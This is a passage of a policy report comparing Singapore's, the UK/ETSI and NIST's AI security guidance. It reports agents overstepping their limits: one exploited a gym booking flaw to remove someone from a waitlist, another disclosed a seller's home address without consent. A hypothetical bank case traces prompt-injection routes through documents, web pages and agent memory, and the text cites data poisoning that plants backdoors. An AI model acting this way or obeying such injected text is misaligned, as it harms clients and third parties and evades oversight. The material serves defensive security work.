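Taint tracing belongs to the first step and comes from conventional software security. The owner marks all data from untrusted sources as tainted, then marks everything the system produces from it as tainted too. A danger point is any place where tainted data can influence a sensitive action. Tracing is less precise with language models because any word a model reads may affect anything it writes, whereas in ordinary software a programmer can often show that an input affects only one part of the output. The safe assumption is that a model's whole output is tainted if any of its input was.

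### Client onboarding, worked through

CSA's examples include automated client onboarding, in which AI agents check applicants and set up their accounts. A simplified, hypothetical bank illustrates the method. Its four agents work in sequence, and an ordinary application passes through all of them without an employee seeing it. The system is therefore highly autonomous, and no person would notice an error before it took effect.

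| Agent | What it reads | What it can do | What an attacker could try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader | The form, passport scan and proof of address | Write details into the client's file | Hide instructions in a document |
| Screener | The client's file, sanctions lists, web pages | Search the lists and the web, write a report | Plant instructions on a web page about the applicant |
| Risk assessor | The file, the report, notes on past cases | Rate the applicant as low, medium or high risk | Argue for a low rating, or leave text in the notes |
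| Account opener | The file and the rating | Open accounts, look up clients, send email | Have it open a false account or email another client's data |

#### Finding where an attacker could act

The applicant supplies the form and the documents, so everything the document reader produces is tainted. The screener reads this material as well as web pages that anyone could have written, so its report is tainted too, as are the rating based on the report and the actions based on the rating. The account opener never sees the passport scan, but a line hidden in the scan can reach it if each earlier agent copies the line into its output. If a bank protected only the agent in direct contact with applicants, the most powerful agent would still be exposed.

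The map also shows a less obvious route through the notes that the risk assessor keeps on past cases so that it treats similar applicants alike. If an attacker's text gets into the notes, it stays there after the bank rejects the application and can influence the ratings of later applicants. The attacker might submit a hopeless first application just to plant text that helps a second one.

#### Ranking the risks

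Every agent in this system handles tainted data, so the bank needs to compare the agents' capabilities to decide where to begin. The document reader can only write to one file, so on its own it can do little damage. The account opener can extend the attack beyond the system by creating an account that criminals will use or by sending data to an outside address.

An attack is more likely when it takes little effort to try. Anyone can apply for an account from home, and a rejected applicant can try again under another name, so the bank should expect attempts to open false accounts. Planting a web page is harder, because the page has to turn up when the screener searches. The bank might rank a false account first, because the attack is easy and the bank has a legal duty to know who its clients are. A leak of other clients' data could do even more harm, but the account opener would have to look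 up the wrong person and then email the result, and the bank can easily prevent that combination. Wrongful rejection of honest applicants ranks lower, provided that they can appeal to an employee.

#### Choosing controls

The bank can remove the most dangerous capabilities during planning and design, before anyone writes code. The account-opening agent needs to create an account for the current applicant but not to search for other clients, so the bank gives it access only to that applicant's file. It doesn't need to compose emails either, so the bank lets it trigger a standard letter, which ordinary software sends to the address on the form. After these two changes, a successful prompt injection can no longer make the agent email another client's data.

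During development, the programmers limit what can pass from one agent to the next. The document reader may return only a name, a date of birth and an address, and ordinary code rejects an invalid date or a name of 300 characters. The screener has to choose its findings from a fixed list and link to its evidence. These restrictions leave hardly any room for hidden instructions, but an instruction in the passport scan could still make the document reader return a false name that is on no sanctions list. The bank therefore also takes the name from the passport's electronic chip, compares the two, and searches the sanctions lists with conventional software. The programmers also have the assessor start every case without notes from earlier ones and apply the bank's written rules instead. This makes the assessor somewhat less consistent, but it prevents hidden instructions from reaching it through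 its memory.

Before deployment, testers submit applications with instructions hidden in scans, forms and web pages, and check what each agent did as well as the final decision. A correct rejection made for the wrong reason is still a warning. The bank opens applicants' files in an isolated environment in case they contain malware. It also decides who can switch the system off and how employees would process applications without it.

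Once the system is running, the bank logs every use of a tool and looks for unusual patterns, such as a sudden rise in low-risk ratings or several applications with the same odd phrase. It tests the system again when it changes the model. The 2024 Guidelines also cover the end of the system's life, when the bank deletes the passport scans it no longer has to keep and closes the agents' accounts.

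#### Judging the remaining risk

Some false applications will still succeed, and human checks can reduce their number. If employees had to check every application, the bank would lose most of the benefit of automation. Suppose they check a random 10% of automatic approvals and recognise every false one they see. By the same formula as for repeated prompt injections, a gang that opens 20 accounts has an 88% chance of losing at least one, and the bank can then search for the others. A criminal who needs only one account has a 90% chance of escaping the check. The bank might accept that risk for accounts with a low transfer limit, and have an employee approve any increase.

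A bank that buys the whole system as an online service cannot make most of these changes. CSA advises it to do the mapping anyway and use it to ask the vendor specific questions, which are harder to answer with marketing material than a general question about security. The bank could ask whether text from one applicant's documents can reach the agent that opens accounts. Rajah & Tann Asia connect this advice with a wider attempt to divide responsibility for AI security between vendors and customers. In cloud computing, which already has such a division, the provider typically secures the data centre and the customer decides who may log in. The division for AI is still under development, so a buyer should settle it in the contract.

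### Coding assistants and fraud detectors

CSA chose its three use cases to cover different levels of autonomy, and the same method leads to different priorities in each. A coding assistant often works beside a developer who can see and reject what it does, but it may be able to run commands on a computer that holds passwords and unpublished code. It also reads documentation and software packages written by strangers. Its operational capabilities are therefore the main concern. An error that the developer misses can also reach every customer who installs the finished software. Useful controls include an isolated computer without real passwords, approval before the assistant installs anything, and the same code review that a careful company would require for human work.

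A fraud detector reads mostly numbers, such as amounts, times and account histories, which leave less room for written instructions than a passport scan or a web page. The more likely attacks are evasion and poisoning of the past cases the system learns from. The detector also has to decide within moments on far more payments than employees could review, so they cannot approve every decision. The owner can limit the harm by restricting the system to actions that are easy to reverse. For example, the system might hold a suspicious payment for an hour but leave closing an account to an employee.

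### Google's test environment

Google ran a test environment for AI agents with Singapore government agencies. Engineers can use such an environment to see how an agent fails with realistic tools and data, without putting live systems at risk. This could have given CSA evidence it could not get from consultation responses, which mostly report opinions and experience that officials cannot check. CSA's announcements of the draft and final addendum do not mention the environment or any findings from it, so they do not show whether it affected the guidance.

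Google's wider partnership with CSA is better documented. CRN Asia's *CSA Singapore announces partnerships with Google, AWS and TRM Labs on cybersecurity* describes agreements announced in October 2025, at the same conference where the government presented the draft addendum. Google agreed to share threat intelligence, take part in joint operations and work with CSA on security tools that use AI. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, agreed to exchange intelligence and hold joint exercises. These agreements are more about using AI for defence and responding to attackers than about securing AI systems. They also mean that CSA works closely with companies whose products its guidance affects, which gives it better access to their engineers but also a reason to avoid a quarrel with them.

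### IMDA's tests, testers and taskforce

The addendum lists the risks an owner should look for but does not specify how to show that the controls work. On 14 October 2026 a second agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes Singapore's communications and media industries, announced three measures that partly fill this gap. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports on all three.

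The first is a guide to testing AI agents before deployment, the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability. It has four steps: identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. IMDA consulted more than 20 industry participants and drew on work by the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a programme for trying out tests on AI applications. Under the guide, testers examine everything an agent does during a task as well as its final output. This matters because an agent can take a harmful action and then give the user a normal reply, as the prompt injection competitions showed.

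IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave examples of failures the guide should help to find. One agent exploited a vulnerability in a gym's booking system to remove another person from a waiting list. Another, handling an online sale, gave the buyer the seller's home address and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. AsiaOne's account mentions no attacker in either case. The agents seem to have pursued their users' aims in ways nobody had authorised, which corresponds to the rogue actions and data disclosure in CSA's addendum. A test made up only of hostile inputs could miss such failures, so testers also need ordinary tasks in which a harmful shortcut is available.

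The second measure is an accreditation programme for testing firms, run by the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that IMDA set up. The foundation examines a firm's technical ability, operations and finances, and accredits it for one year and only for particular kinds of test. The first five firms are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Accreditation addresses the problem that Anderson and Moore describe, since a buyer who cannot judge an AI product usually cannot judge its tester either. But the foundation does not accredit the systems that these firms test, and a company can still deploy an agent that did poorly in an accredited firm's tests.

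PwC, Resaro and Vulcan are also among the firms that CSA's addendum names. Singapore is small and has few such specialists, so this overlap is natural. But these firms stand to gain when guidance encourages testing, which is a reason for agencies to publish what each firm proposed.

IMDA's third measure is the Frontier AI Resilience and Security Taskforce, which brings together more than 20 leaders and experts from telecommunications, media, cyber security and AI. It deals with attackers who use AI, a subject that CSA left out of the addendum. The members are to work on responding faster, strengthening critical systems and sharing intelligence about new methods of attack. IMDA expects them to publish a report with practical guidelines in the first half of 2027. Industry experts will help write the recommendations from the start, as they did with the addendum. Because the recommendations are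 for a single sector, whose firms have similar networks and face similar attackers, they can be more specific than a text for every system owner in the country.

### Evidence of uptake

There are no public figures on how many organisations follow the Guidelines, the Companion Guide or the addendum. CSA has no register of users and issues no certificate for following them. It does run a labelling scheme for connected consumer devices, so labelled products can be counted. A survey could provide an estimate for AI, but its questions would have to cover particular controls, because a firm that has only read the addendum and one that has removed its agents' unnecessary permissions could both truthfully say they "use" it.

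The available evidence shows interest in the Guidelines and the addendum, but not what a Singaporean bank or hospital has changed in its systems. The 28 submissions in 2024 show that some firms cared enough about the text to comment on it. Law firms sent their clients summaries of the addendum, presumably because they expected clients to be interested. Sotiropoulos lists the Guidelines and the Companion Guide among the references of the implementation guide for the UK code, so CSA's work has reached people writing guidance abroad.

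There is no evidence on harm either. The addendum was less than six months old in early December 2026, and many owners will have needed that long to map their workflows and change their agents' permissions. Singapore's request that AI firms report incidents could eventually supply some of the missing data. But CSA would also need to know which affected organisations had followed the guidance before it could connect a fall in incidents with it.

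## The United Kingdom's code and the European standard made from it

The UK government published much more than CSA did about how respondents changed its text. It released the draft, the final version and a reply to the comments on each principle, so an outsider can follow a single requirement from the first guidelines to the European standard, EN 304 223, which is the fifth version of the text.

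### The international guidelines of 2023

Twenty-three agencies from 18 countries, including CSA, put their names to NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. NCSC's *UK develops new global guidelines for AI security* describes the guidelines as written "in partnership with industry", and their acknowledgements list 17 outside contributors. Eleven are technology companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind separately), including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the other six are research institutes and university centres. All the companies build or sell AI technology, and the list includes no hospital, bank or retailer that mainly uses it.

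In the guidelines, NCSC and CISA nevertheless argue that the provider of an AI component should take responsibility for the security of everyone further along the supply chain, because users seldom know enough to judge the component's risks. They want providers to make safe settings the default and to give customers good security logs at no extra charge. Neither measure became a provision of the UK code. DSIT may have left them to its separate code for software vendors, which it also expects AI firms to follow.

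CISA (2023) described the guidelines as a complement to the US voluntary commitments on AI. The guidelines address the reader directly and describe what a well-run organisation does ("You know where your assets reside"), but they seldom specify which firm in a supply chain should do it. DSIT's draft kept many of the headings and rewrote the descriptions as instructions to named roles, most using "shall" or "should".

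### How two provisions changed

One provision concerns restoring a system to a "known good state", a version saved before an attack, and the other concerns the cryptographic hashes that recipients use to check files.

| Version | Restoring a known good state | Hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, November 2023 | The reader "can restore to a known good state" after a compromise | The reader shares hashes or signatures of model files and datasets as soon as training ends |
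| Draft code, May 2024 | System operators "shall have the ability" to do it | Developers "should" include hashes or signatures in their documentation |
| Final code, January 2025 | System operators "shall" adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI, and "should" ensure that they can restore a known good state | Developers "shall release" hashes for the model components they make available to others |
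| Technical specification, April 2025 | Same wording | Same wording |
| European standard, December 2025 | Same wording | Same wording |

The two provisions changed in opposite directions, and DSIT attributes both changes to respondents. It is a little odd that the final code requires a system operator to create, test and maintain a recovery plan but only recommends having the ability to recover. This may be because many operators rent their AI system from a supplier who holds the saved versions, so they could not promise to restore one themselves.

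The provision on hashes became stricter but narrower. It no longer covers datasets, and a developer who shares no components has no hashes to release. Respondents had pointed out that a hash is useful only if the recipient gets it, which is a good reason for the change. Calculating a hash costs almost nothing, whereas keeping restorable copies of a whole system can be expensive. DSIT's account does not show whether cost decided either change, or which respondents asked for it.

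ETSI renumbered these provisions but kept their wording. Its technical specification and European standard follow the code closely, section by section, and differ mostly in definitions and references. Firms have the most formal power in a standards body, but nearly all the substantive changes came earlier, while DSIT still had sole control of the draft. A firm that skipped the consultation and waited for ETSI would have missed the chance to influence most of them.

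### What respondents changed

DSIT received 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations, according to its *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025). Many came from trade bodies that represented several firms. Of the 72 organisations that gave the location of their headquarters, 54% were in the UK, 26% in North America and 7% (about five) in the rest of Europe, where the text later became a standard.

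Of 116 respondents, 80% supported the plan for a voluntary code and a global standard. Only 45% of 107 respondents thought the draft gave enough detail to improve security, while 32% did not and 23% were unsure. DSIT called the 45% "a majority", though it was less than half, and cited it as one reason for not adding more detail to the code. Even among those who thought the detail was sufficient, the most common comment was a request for more.

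The extra detail went into the implementation guide that DSIT commissioned from Sotiropoulos at Kainos. DSIT also moved some of the draft's requirements there. The draft required developers to document attackers' possible motives and routes of attack, but the final version leaves this to the guide. Firms therefore got more help, but they can ignore the guide and still claim to follow the code. ETSI has its own accompanying guide, TR 104 128, and DSIT submitted the British guide as the basis for it.

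#### New roles and a thirteenth principle

The draft assigned duties to developers, system operators and "data controllers", and named end-users as the people to protect. Of 109 respondents, 62% accepted this scheme. DSIT replaced "data controller" with "data custodian" because the older term already has a fixed meaning in data protection law. It also extended "developer" to anyone who adapts an existing model, and added "affected entities" for people and technologies that an AI system may affect although they do not use it. But the definition of "affected entities" mistakenly covers those "not directly affected by AI systems", which taken literally includes almost everyone. ETSI copied the phrase into the European standard.

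Half of the 100 respondents to another question wanted further principles or provisions. Many of their suggestions concerned ethics, bias or safety, which DSIT rejected as outside the scope of a security code. It added a thirteenth principle, on the end of a system's life, partly because some respondents had raised the subject (fewer than 15% of those who commented) and partly to match international definitions of the AI life cycle, which can include retirement.

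#### Looser and stricter wording

DSIT loosened several requirements in the final code. The draft required organisations to review their training material on AI security at least every six months, but the final code requires them to do so "regularly". DSIT removed all such time limits to avoid being too prescriptive, which helps explain why Sotiropoulos had to interpret "regularly" in his guide. DSIT also dropped a recommendation to use red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would, after respondents objected that no agreed international framework for it existed. The final code recommends using independent security testers but does not specify their methods.

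The draft would also have made developers validate that public training data could not compromise their security. Now they must document where the data came from and how they used it. This requirement is weaker but more realistic. If 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues found, hardly any developer could guarantee that a large collection of web pages is clean. With good records, a developer who later learns of a poisoned website can at least check whether its text was in the training data.

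Other duties became stricter. The draft recommended giving users guidance on how to use an AI system, and the final code requires it. Logging also became mandatory, but the wording changed from all "inputs and outputs" to "system and user actions" after respondents found the original phrase confusing. The new phrase does not clearly include the full text that a model reads and writes, which David C of the NCSC recommends keeping.

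### What the government refused

DSIT declined to add more detailed sub-provisions to the code or to make it legally binding immediately. Some respondents had asked for legal force, both in answering the general question about the plan and in commenting on the alternatives DSIT had considered. DSIT cited the 80% who supported its approach and said it would concentrate on the standard. The size of the minority is unclear. DSIT called a theme "frequently cited" if 15% of those who commented on a question had raised it, and only 32 people commented on the plan, so five could have been enough.

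Parts of industry argued the opposite. The trade association techUK reported the view that a code of practice should by definition contain only principles or recommendations. It also asked the government to explain how it would decide whether to regulate, because the voluntary code for connected consumer devices had led to legislation. A firm that expects this to happen again has reason both to take a voluntary code seriously and to argue for weaker wording before the code becomes law.

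A few respondents wanted a certification scheme so that firms could prove they followed the code. DSIT had argued in 2024 that industry should lead any such scheme and that countries should first agree on the requirements. A certificate based on a purely British text might have been of little use to firms that sell abroad, but without a certificate, buyers have to rely on the supplier's own claim that it follows the code.

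### The final structure

ETSI (2025) counts 72 separately trackable items under the 13 principles, spread over five phases of a system's life. The European standard also has 72 items. Of these, 49 include at least one duty that is mandatory for a firm that claims to conform, and the other 23 contain only recommendations.

| Phase | Subjects of the principles | Items | Items with a "shall" |
|---|---|---|---|
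| Secure design | 1–4: staff awareness, system design, threats and risks, human responsibility | 26 | 18 |
| Secure development | 5–9: assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing | 31 | 22 |
| Secure deployment | 10: information and support for users | 5 | 4 |
| Secure maintenance | 11–12: updates, monitoring | 8 | 3 |
| Secure end of life | 13: disposal of data and models | 2 | 2 |

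The ETSI standard is stricter about preparation than about what happens afterwards. Its principle on monitoring requires operators to keep logs but only recommends that they analyse them. A firm could therefore conform without reading its logs, and so miss an attack in progress. Four of the five items on human responsibility are also recommendations.

Developers must keep records of their models, data and design. They must also test what they release, supply security updates where possible, and warn system operators about threats they cannot remove. System operators, who put an AI system into use, must assess its risks, limit its permissions, test it before launch, and keep users informed. Data custodians decide who may use which data, and must make sure that a system's purpose suits the sensitivity of its data. One organisation can hold all three roles. End-users' only duty is to protect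 sensitive data from unauthorised access.

### A small firm buys a chatbot

Suppose a furniture shop with 12 employees buys a chatbot for its website to answer customers' questions about deliveries and returns. A software vendor runs the chatbot, using a language model from a large AI company.

The shop is a system operator because DSIT puts organisations that only use other firms' AI components in this group. It is also a data custodian for the order records that the chatbot uses. The AI company is a developer. The vendor is both a developer of the chatbot and a system operator, since it deploys AI for customers under contract. A company that only resold the chatbot, without developing or deploying it, would probably fall outside the code.

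An organisation's role under the code does not depend on its size. Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security with the UK's new code* (2025) gives the example of a small organisation that counts as a developer because it develops a language model for uses such as legal research. If the furniture shop had the model trained further on its own past conversations, it could also become a developer and would then have to document that data.

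#### Before the purchase

The standard requires the shop to assess the chatbot's security risks and investigate the vendor. It also recommends that the shop ensure the vendor follows the standard. Useful questions include who can read customers' conversations, whether the vendor or the AI company trains models on them, and what the chatbot can access besides the order records.

Next, the shop must limit the chatbot's permissions to what its job requires. To answer a question about a delivery, the chatbot needs only the status of one order, which ordinary software can supply once the customer enters an order number and postcode. The chatbot does not need to search the whole customer list or issue refunds. With these limits, a customer may still use a direct prompt injection to make it promise a discount, but cannot make it reveal another customer's address.

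#### Before the launch

The shop must analyse the remaining threats and choose controls, but ETSI lets it consider the cost of the controls and its own tolerance for risk. This flexibility is sensible for a firm of 12 people. It also makes the requirement hard to check, because two shops could both justify very different choices.

Testing is harder for a small firm. Operators must test the system before they deploy it, with the developer's support, and must re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. A shop cannot repeat a large AI company's tests, but it could reasonably ask the vendor for recent results and then try 50 questions of its own, including some that try to make the chatbot reveal another customer's order or ignore its instructions. The standard does not specify whether this is enough.

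The shop also needs several short documents:

- an inventory of the chatbot's parts and the data connected to it;
- a public page explaining how to report a security weakness;
- a plan for incidents and recovery, which it has to test, covering who switches the chatbot off and how customers then get answers;
- a notice telling customers how the shop uses and stores their data, what the chatbot is for and where it may fail.

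Employees must learn about AI security as part of their ordinary security training. Someone who answers customers' emails, for example, might learn to recognise a complaint that the chatbot has revealed another customer's order.

#### While the chatbot is running

The shop must keep logs, pass on security updates, and tell customers before it changes the model. An online service can switch to a new model overnight, so the shop can tell customers in advance only if the vendor gives it notice. The contract should therefore require a notice period, which would also give the shop time to repeat its 50 questions.

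Developers who know of a threat they cannot remove have to tell the operator, who must tell the users. Prompt injection is such a threat for any chatbot based on a language model. The shop might warn customers not to type card numbers into the chat or rely on the chatbot for the terms of a refund. When the shop stops using the chatbot, it has to securely delete the data and settings, so the contract should require the vendor to delete its copies too.

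Of the two provisions compared earlier, the one that DSIT relaxed matters more to this shop. If someone alters the returns policy that the chatbot reads, the shop needs an earlier copy to restore. The shop would be wise to treat the recommendation to keep one as a requirement, especially as saving a copy of a few documents takes little effort. The provision that DSIT made stricter does nothing directly for the shop, which never receives a model file whose hash it could check.

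### Cost, skills and the number of codes

About three quarters of the standard's 49 mandatory items name system operators or apply to every organisation, so the shop has many to meet. Of 65 organisations that answered a question about the code's effects, 62% expected it to affect them financially or in other ways, but very few supplied figures. Respondents also worried that they would lack the staff and that specialists would be hard to find.

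DSIT replied that a successful attack costs more than good security. The comparison is incomplete, because an attack may never come and the measures may not stop it. Spending is worthwhile on financial grounds only if

*c* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) · *L*

where *c* is the yearly cost of the measures, *L* is the loss from a successful attack, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the yearly chances of one without and with the measures. If the shop's measures cost £2,000 a year and an attack would cost it £20,000, they pay for themselves only if they lower the yearly chance of an attack by more than ten percentage points. These figures are invented, and DSIT gave no real ones for the code. The inequality also leaves out losses to customers, which are one of the main reasons for having a baseline at all.

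DSIT offered more help with skills. It expected the guide to help small firms in particular, and pointed to its support for the body that sets professional standards in cyber security. A study it commissioned also found that a significant number of companies already sold services corresponding to parts of the code. These services may solve the shortage of knowledge, but small firms still have to pay for them.

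The number of government codes confused some respondents. DSIT publishes the codes as modules, from general advice for every organisation to guidance on particular technologies, and firms are meant to combine those that fit their business. The AI code is an addendum to the software code, and DSIT's draft also expected organisations to follow a third code, on how company leaders should manage cyber risk. Combining them would be harder for the owner of a furniture shop than for a software firm with its own security team, because the owner would first have to find out which codes apply. DSIT defended the modular approach but promised to explain it better and to give industry a consistent message.

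Small firms also have little power over dominant suppliers. The draft obliged developers and operators to require the same security of their AI suppliers as of their other software suppliers, but a small firm could hardly demand this of one of the world's largest technology companies. The final code asks them instead to follow secure supply-chain processes. An operator that chooses a poorly documented or poorly secured component has to justify the choice in writing, add its own controls, and share the explanation with users. DSIT gives the lack of any other supplier as an example of a justification. This lets small firms conform, but it leaves the buyer with the paperwork and puts little pressure on the supplier. DSIT had considered the effect on competition when it compared policies, and a stricter rule might have hurt small buyers more than large suppliers.

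### From code to European standard

DSIT chose ETSI because industry has a large role there, the standards are free, and the process is usually fast. In this case, ETSI published the technical specification less than three months after the code. The approval procedure for the European standard then ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and ETSI adopted the text on the last day. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025, and Slovenia's followed in 2026. National adoption adds a standard to a country's catalogue but does not oblige firms to use it.

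One of the few notable changes at ETSI was to the status of other organisations' documents. The code cites government and company publications at the start of most principles. The technical specification listed 21 of them, including frameworks from Google, Amazon, Cisco, OpenAI and Nvidia, as "necessary for the application" of the text, which is ETSI's standard wording for such references. Read strictly, this would have made publications from a few large suppliers part of a public requirement, even though a supplier can rewrite its framework at any time. In the European standard, the 21 documents are background reading and are not required for conformity.

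#### The EU AI Act

The technical specification also linked the code's roles to those in the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on AI. The Act places most of its duties on "providers", who put AI systems on the market or into service, and fewer on "deployers", who use them. ETSI (2025) notes that developers can be providers, and that system operators can be deployers, or providers if they change the system. Lewis Silkin treat the pairs of terms as equivalent, which is convenient, but a firm cannot reliably infer its legal position from its role in the standard.

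These definitions are the standard's only link to the Act. It does not list which of the Act's requirements a firm would meet by following it. Firms that follow a harmonised standard are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers, but EN 304 223 came from ETSI's own members and does not appear to be harmonised. Its entry in the Estonian catalogue gives "None" under directives and regulations. A company can use the standard to organise its security work and as evidence of care, but it still has to show separately that it complies with the Act.

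#### Checking conformity

ETSI's companion document, TS 104 216, explains how to evaluate AI systems against the standard. It gives assessors a common method, which the British code lacked. But ETSI lists it as optional, and the standard does not require an outside assessor, so a supplier may test its own product and announce that it conforms. If a vendor makes this claim, the furniture shop should ask who did the assessment, which product and version it covered, and which recommendations the vendor chose not to follow.

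#### The promised evaluation

The code's official page, DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), lists no update since 31 January 2025, so it has neither the evaluation DSIT promised in 2024 nor the revision meant to align the code with the ETSI standard. The delay to the revision does little harm, since the two texts are so similar. The missing evaluation matters more, because DSIT meant to use it in deciding whether to regulate, and the code has now been in use for almost two years.

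## The US standards institute's AI profile and control overlays

NIST is writing two sets of AI security guidelines. Its Cyber AI Profile lists results that an organisation should achieve, such as knowing which accounts its AI systems use. Its control overlays list specific measures for particular kinds of AI system. NIST published the profile's concept paper in February 2025 and has finished neither set, whereas CSA and DSIT each took about eight months to turn a public draft into a final text. However, NIST has invited comments at many more points than either of them did.

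### "Super Intelligence" in federal documents

Both projects have changed their names. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI". According to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), the order applies to websites, reports, policy documents and correspondence but not to statutes. The stated reason is that today's systems far exceed what people had in mind when the older term came into use.

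The order did not change which systems federal guidance covers. It defines Super Intelligence as what an existing statute calls artificial intelligence, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. The federal term therefore covers a program that predicts when a pump will fail, while AI companies usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions remain in place for now. But the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

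On 20 October NIST renamed its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS). It did not change documents it had already issued, so the draft on the "Cyber SI Profile" web page is still called the "Cyber AI Profile". Anyone looking for US guidance now has to search under both names. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence", so state and federal documents on the same systems may use different terms.

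### How NIST drafts in the open

NIST first publishes a concept paper explaining what it plans to write and why, and asks whether anyone needs it. It then alternates between meetings and drafts.

| Date | Step | What NIST got from it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Concept paper | Comments that set the agenda of the first workshop |
| April 2025 | First workshop | Critical topics, and a request for more practical guidance |
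| August–September 2025 | Three online sessions, one for each area of the profile | Priorities within each area |
| 16 December 2025 | Preliminary draft, open for comment until 30 January | More than 1,400 comments, together with the second workshop |
| 14 January 2026 | Second workshop | Reactions to the draft and experience of applying such guidance |
| 28 April–12 May 2026 | Three online sessions | Reactions to the changes NIST was considering |

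NIST had not published the next version, which it calls the initial public draft, by mid-November 2026, when its *Cyber SI Profile* page listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST's plan from the spring includes a third workshop and perhaps a second public draft before the final text.

Between meetings, the drafting team collects threats and countermeasures from published documents and from the meetings, checks how far NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework already covers them, and writes down whatever is specific to AI. A participant's remark is therefore one source among many, and it affects the text only if the team finds that the general framework does not already cover the point.

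#### Members and authors

The preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), has nine authors, two from NIST and seven from MITRE, the non-profit that also maintains ATLAS. The profile's community of interest has 6,500 members, who receive announcements and invitations but did not write the profile. Anyone can join by filling in a form.

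The number of people who influenced the text is between nine and 6,500. NIST limited attendance at the online sessions in summer 2025 to 500, according to its *There’s Still Time to Register! NCCoE Cyber AI Profile Virtual Working Sessions*, so at most one member in 13 could have attended at a time. The 1,400 comments don't show how many commenters there were, since a single trade association can send dozens. Membership is better evidence of interest in the subject than of agreement with the draft, and it doesn't show how many organisations will follow the finished profile.

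### What the profile contains

The Cybersecurity Framework divides an organisation's security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Each function contains categories, and each category contains subcategories that each describe a single outcome. Each organisation chooses how to achieve these outcomes. A community profile applies the framework to one sector or technology, and the Cyber AI Profile applies it to AI. For every outcome, the profile describes what is different about securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attackers who use AI.

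One outcome under "protect" is that the organisation manages the identities and credentials of its authorised users, services and hardware. Under securing AI, the profile explains that an AI system may need its own account so that investigators can trace its actions. Under defence, it suggests that AI could notice unusual logins that older rules miss, and that a defensive AI agent also needs its own identity. Under thwarting attacks, it lists no measures specific to AI and states that "Standard cybersecurity practices apply", but adds that AI will make it easier for attackers to obtain credentials.

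The draft also gives each outcome a priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational) in each of the three areas. In an example NIST used in April 2026, managing identities was a high priority for securing AI and for thwarting attacks, and a moderate priority for defence.

Each entry refers readers to more detailed documents, such as other NIST publications, ATLAS, OWASP's AI Exchange and a security framework from the software company Databricks. NIST asked commenters which further standards and guidelines it should cite. A company can therefore have its framework cited in the profile without contributing to the wording, as happened with large suppliers' publications in ETSI's first specification.

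### What participants asked for

At the January workshop, participants asked for more examples involving AI agents, which they thought might need special treatment in all three areas. They also wanted use cases, tables that readers can filter, and help with testing AI systems. NIST reports that participants asked for the profile to avoid guidelines so specific that they would soon be out of date.

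These requests are hard to satisfy in one document. A worked example of an agent is useful because it names particular tools and permissions, but those details go out of date fastest. NIST had already divided the work. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains that NIST launched the overlays as a separate project in August 2025, after participants in the first workshop asked for practical help. This is the clearest case of participants changing NIST's plans. The profile can then stay general, while NIST revises the overlays more often. CSA made a similar division between its Guidelines and its Companion Guide.

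#### The priority levels

Commenters on the profile wanted NIST to explain how it had chosen the priorities. They also suggested clearer definitions, different names for the priority levels, and an additional level. They found it confusing that the same outcome could have different priorities in different areas.

NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) sets out four possible responses, of which NIST preferred removing the priorities altogether, although its summary of the comments contains no request to do so. NIST argued that priorities would become outdated quickly as AI changed and would make the profile harder to combine with profiles for particular industries. In the area of defence, it was also unclear whether a high priority meant an urgent need or a good opportunity.

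These are reasonable arguments, but the change would make the profile much less useful to a small organisation. NIST promised "prioritized cybersecurity guidelines" in the preliminary draft, and a firm with one security specialist needs to know where to start. Without the levels, that specialist would have to read the notes on every outcome and work out an order alone. NIST (2026) removed similar tables of criticality from its revised profile for semiconductor manufacturers, released on 2 December.

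#### The phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply"

Commenters called this phrase ambiguous because organisations define standard practice differently, and some have to follow regulations that define it for them. NIST proposed a new phrase to indicate that it had identified no considerations specific to AI.

Commenters also wanted NIST to make clear that organisations should still apply established practices to their AI systems. One candidate definition did this and also mentioned the channels through which an AI system produces output and takes actions. NIST preferred a shorter definition, under which a firm's existing security programme is "sufficient for AI systems" within the limits of acceptable risk. That is true only if the programme already covers the firm's AI systems. A company that reviews employees' access rights every year but has never listed its AI agents' accounts could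 read the shorter definition and wrongly conclude that it has nothing more to do.

NIST presented both changes as proposals and asked participants for their views. The initial public draft will show which it adopted.

### The control overlays

NIST's *Special Publication 800-53* catalogues security and privacy controls for all kinds of information systems. Few organisations need all of the controls, so a companion volume, SP 800-53B, selects baselines for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. An overlay adapts a baseline to a particular kind of system. NIST expects the controls for AI to be largely similar to those for other software, and many organisations already know the catalogue.

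The overlays project has five use cases, which NIST plans to cover in four volumes after an introductory one.

| Volume | Subject | State in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NISTIR 8605 | Overview and method | Outline from January 2026 |
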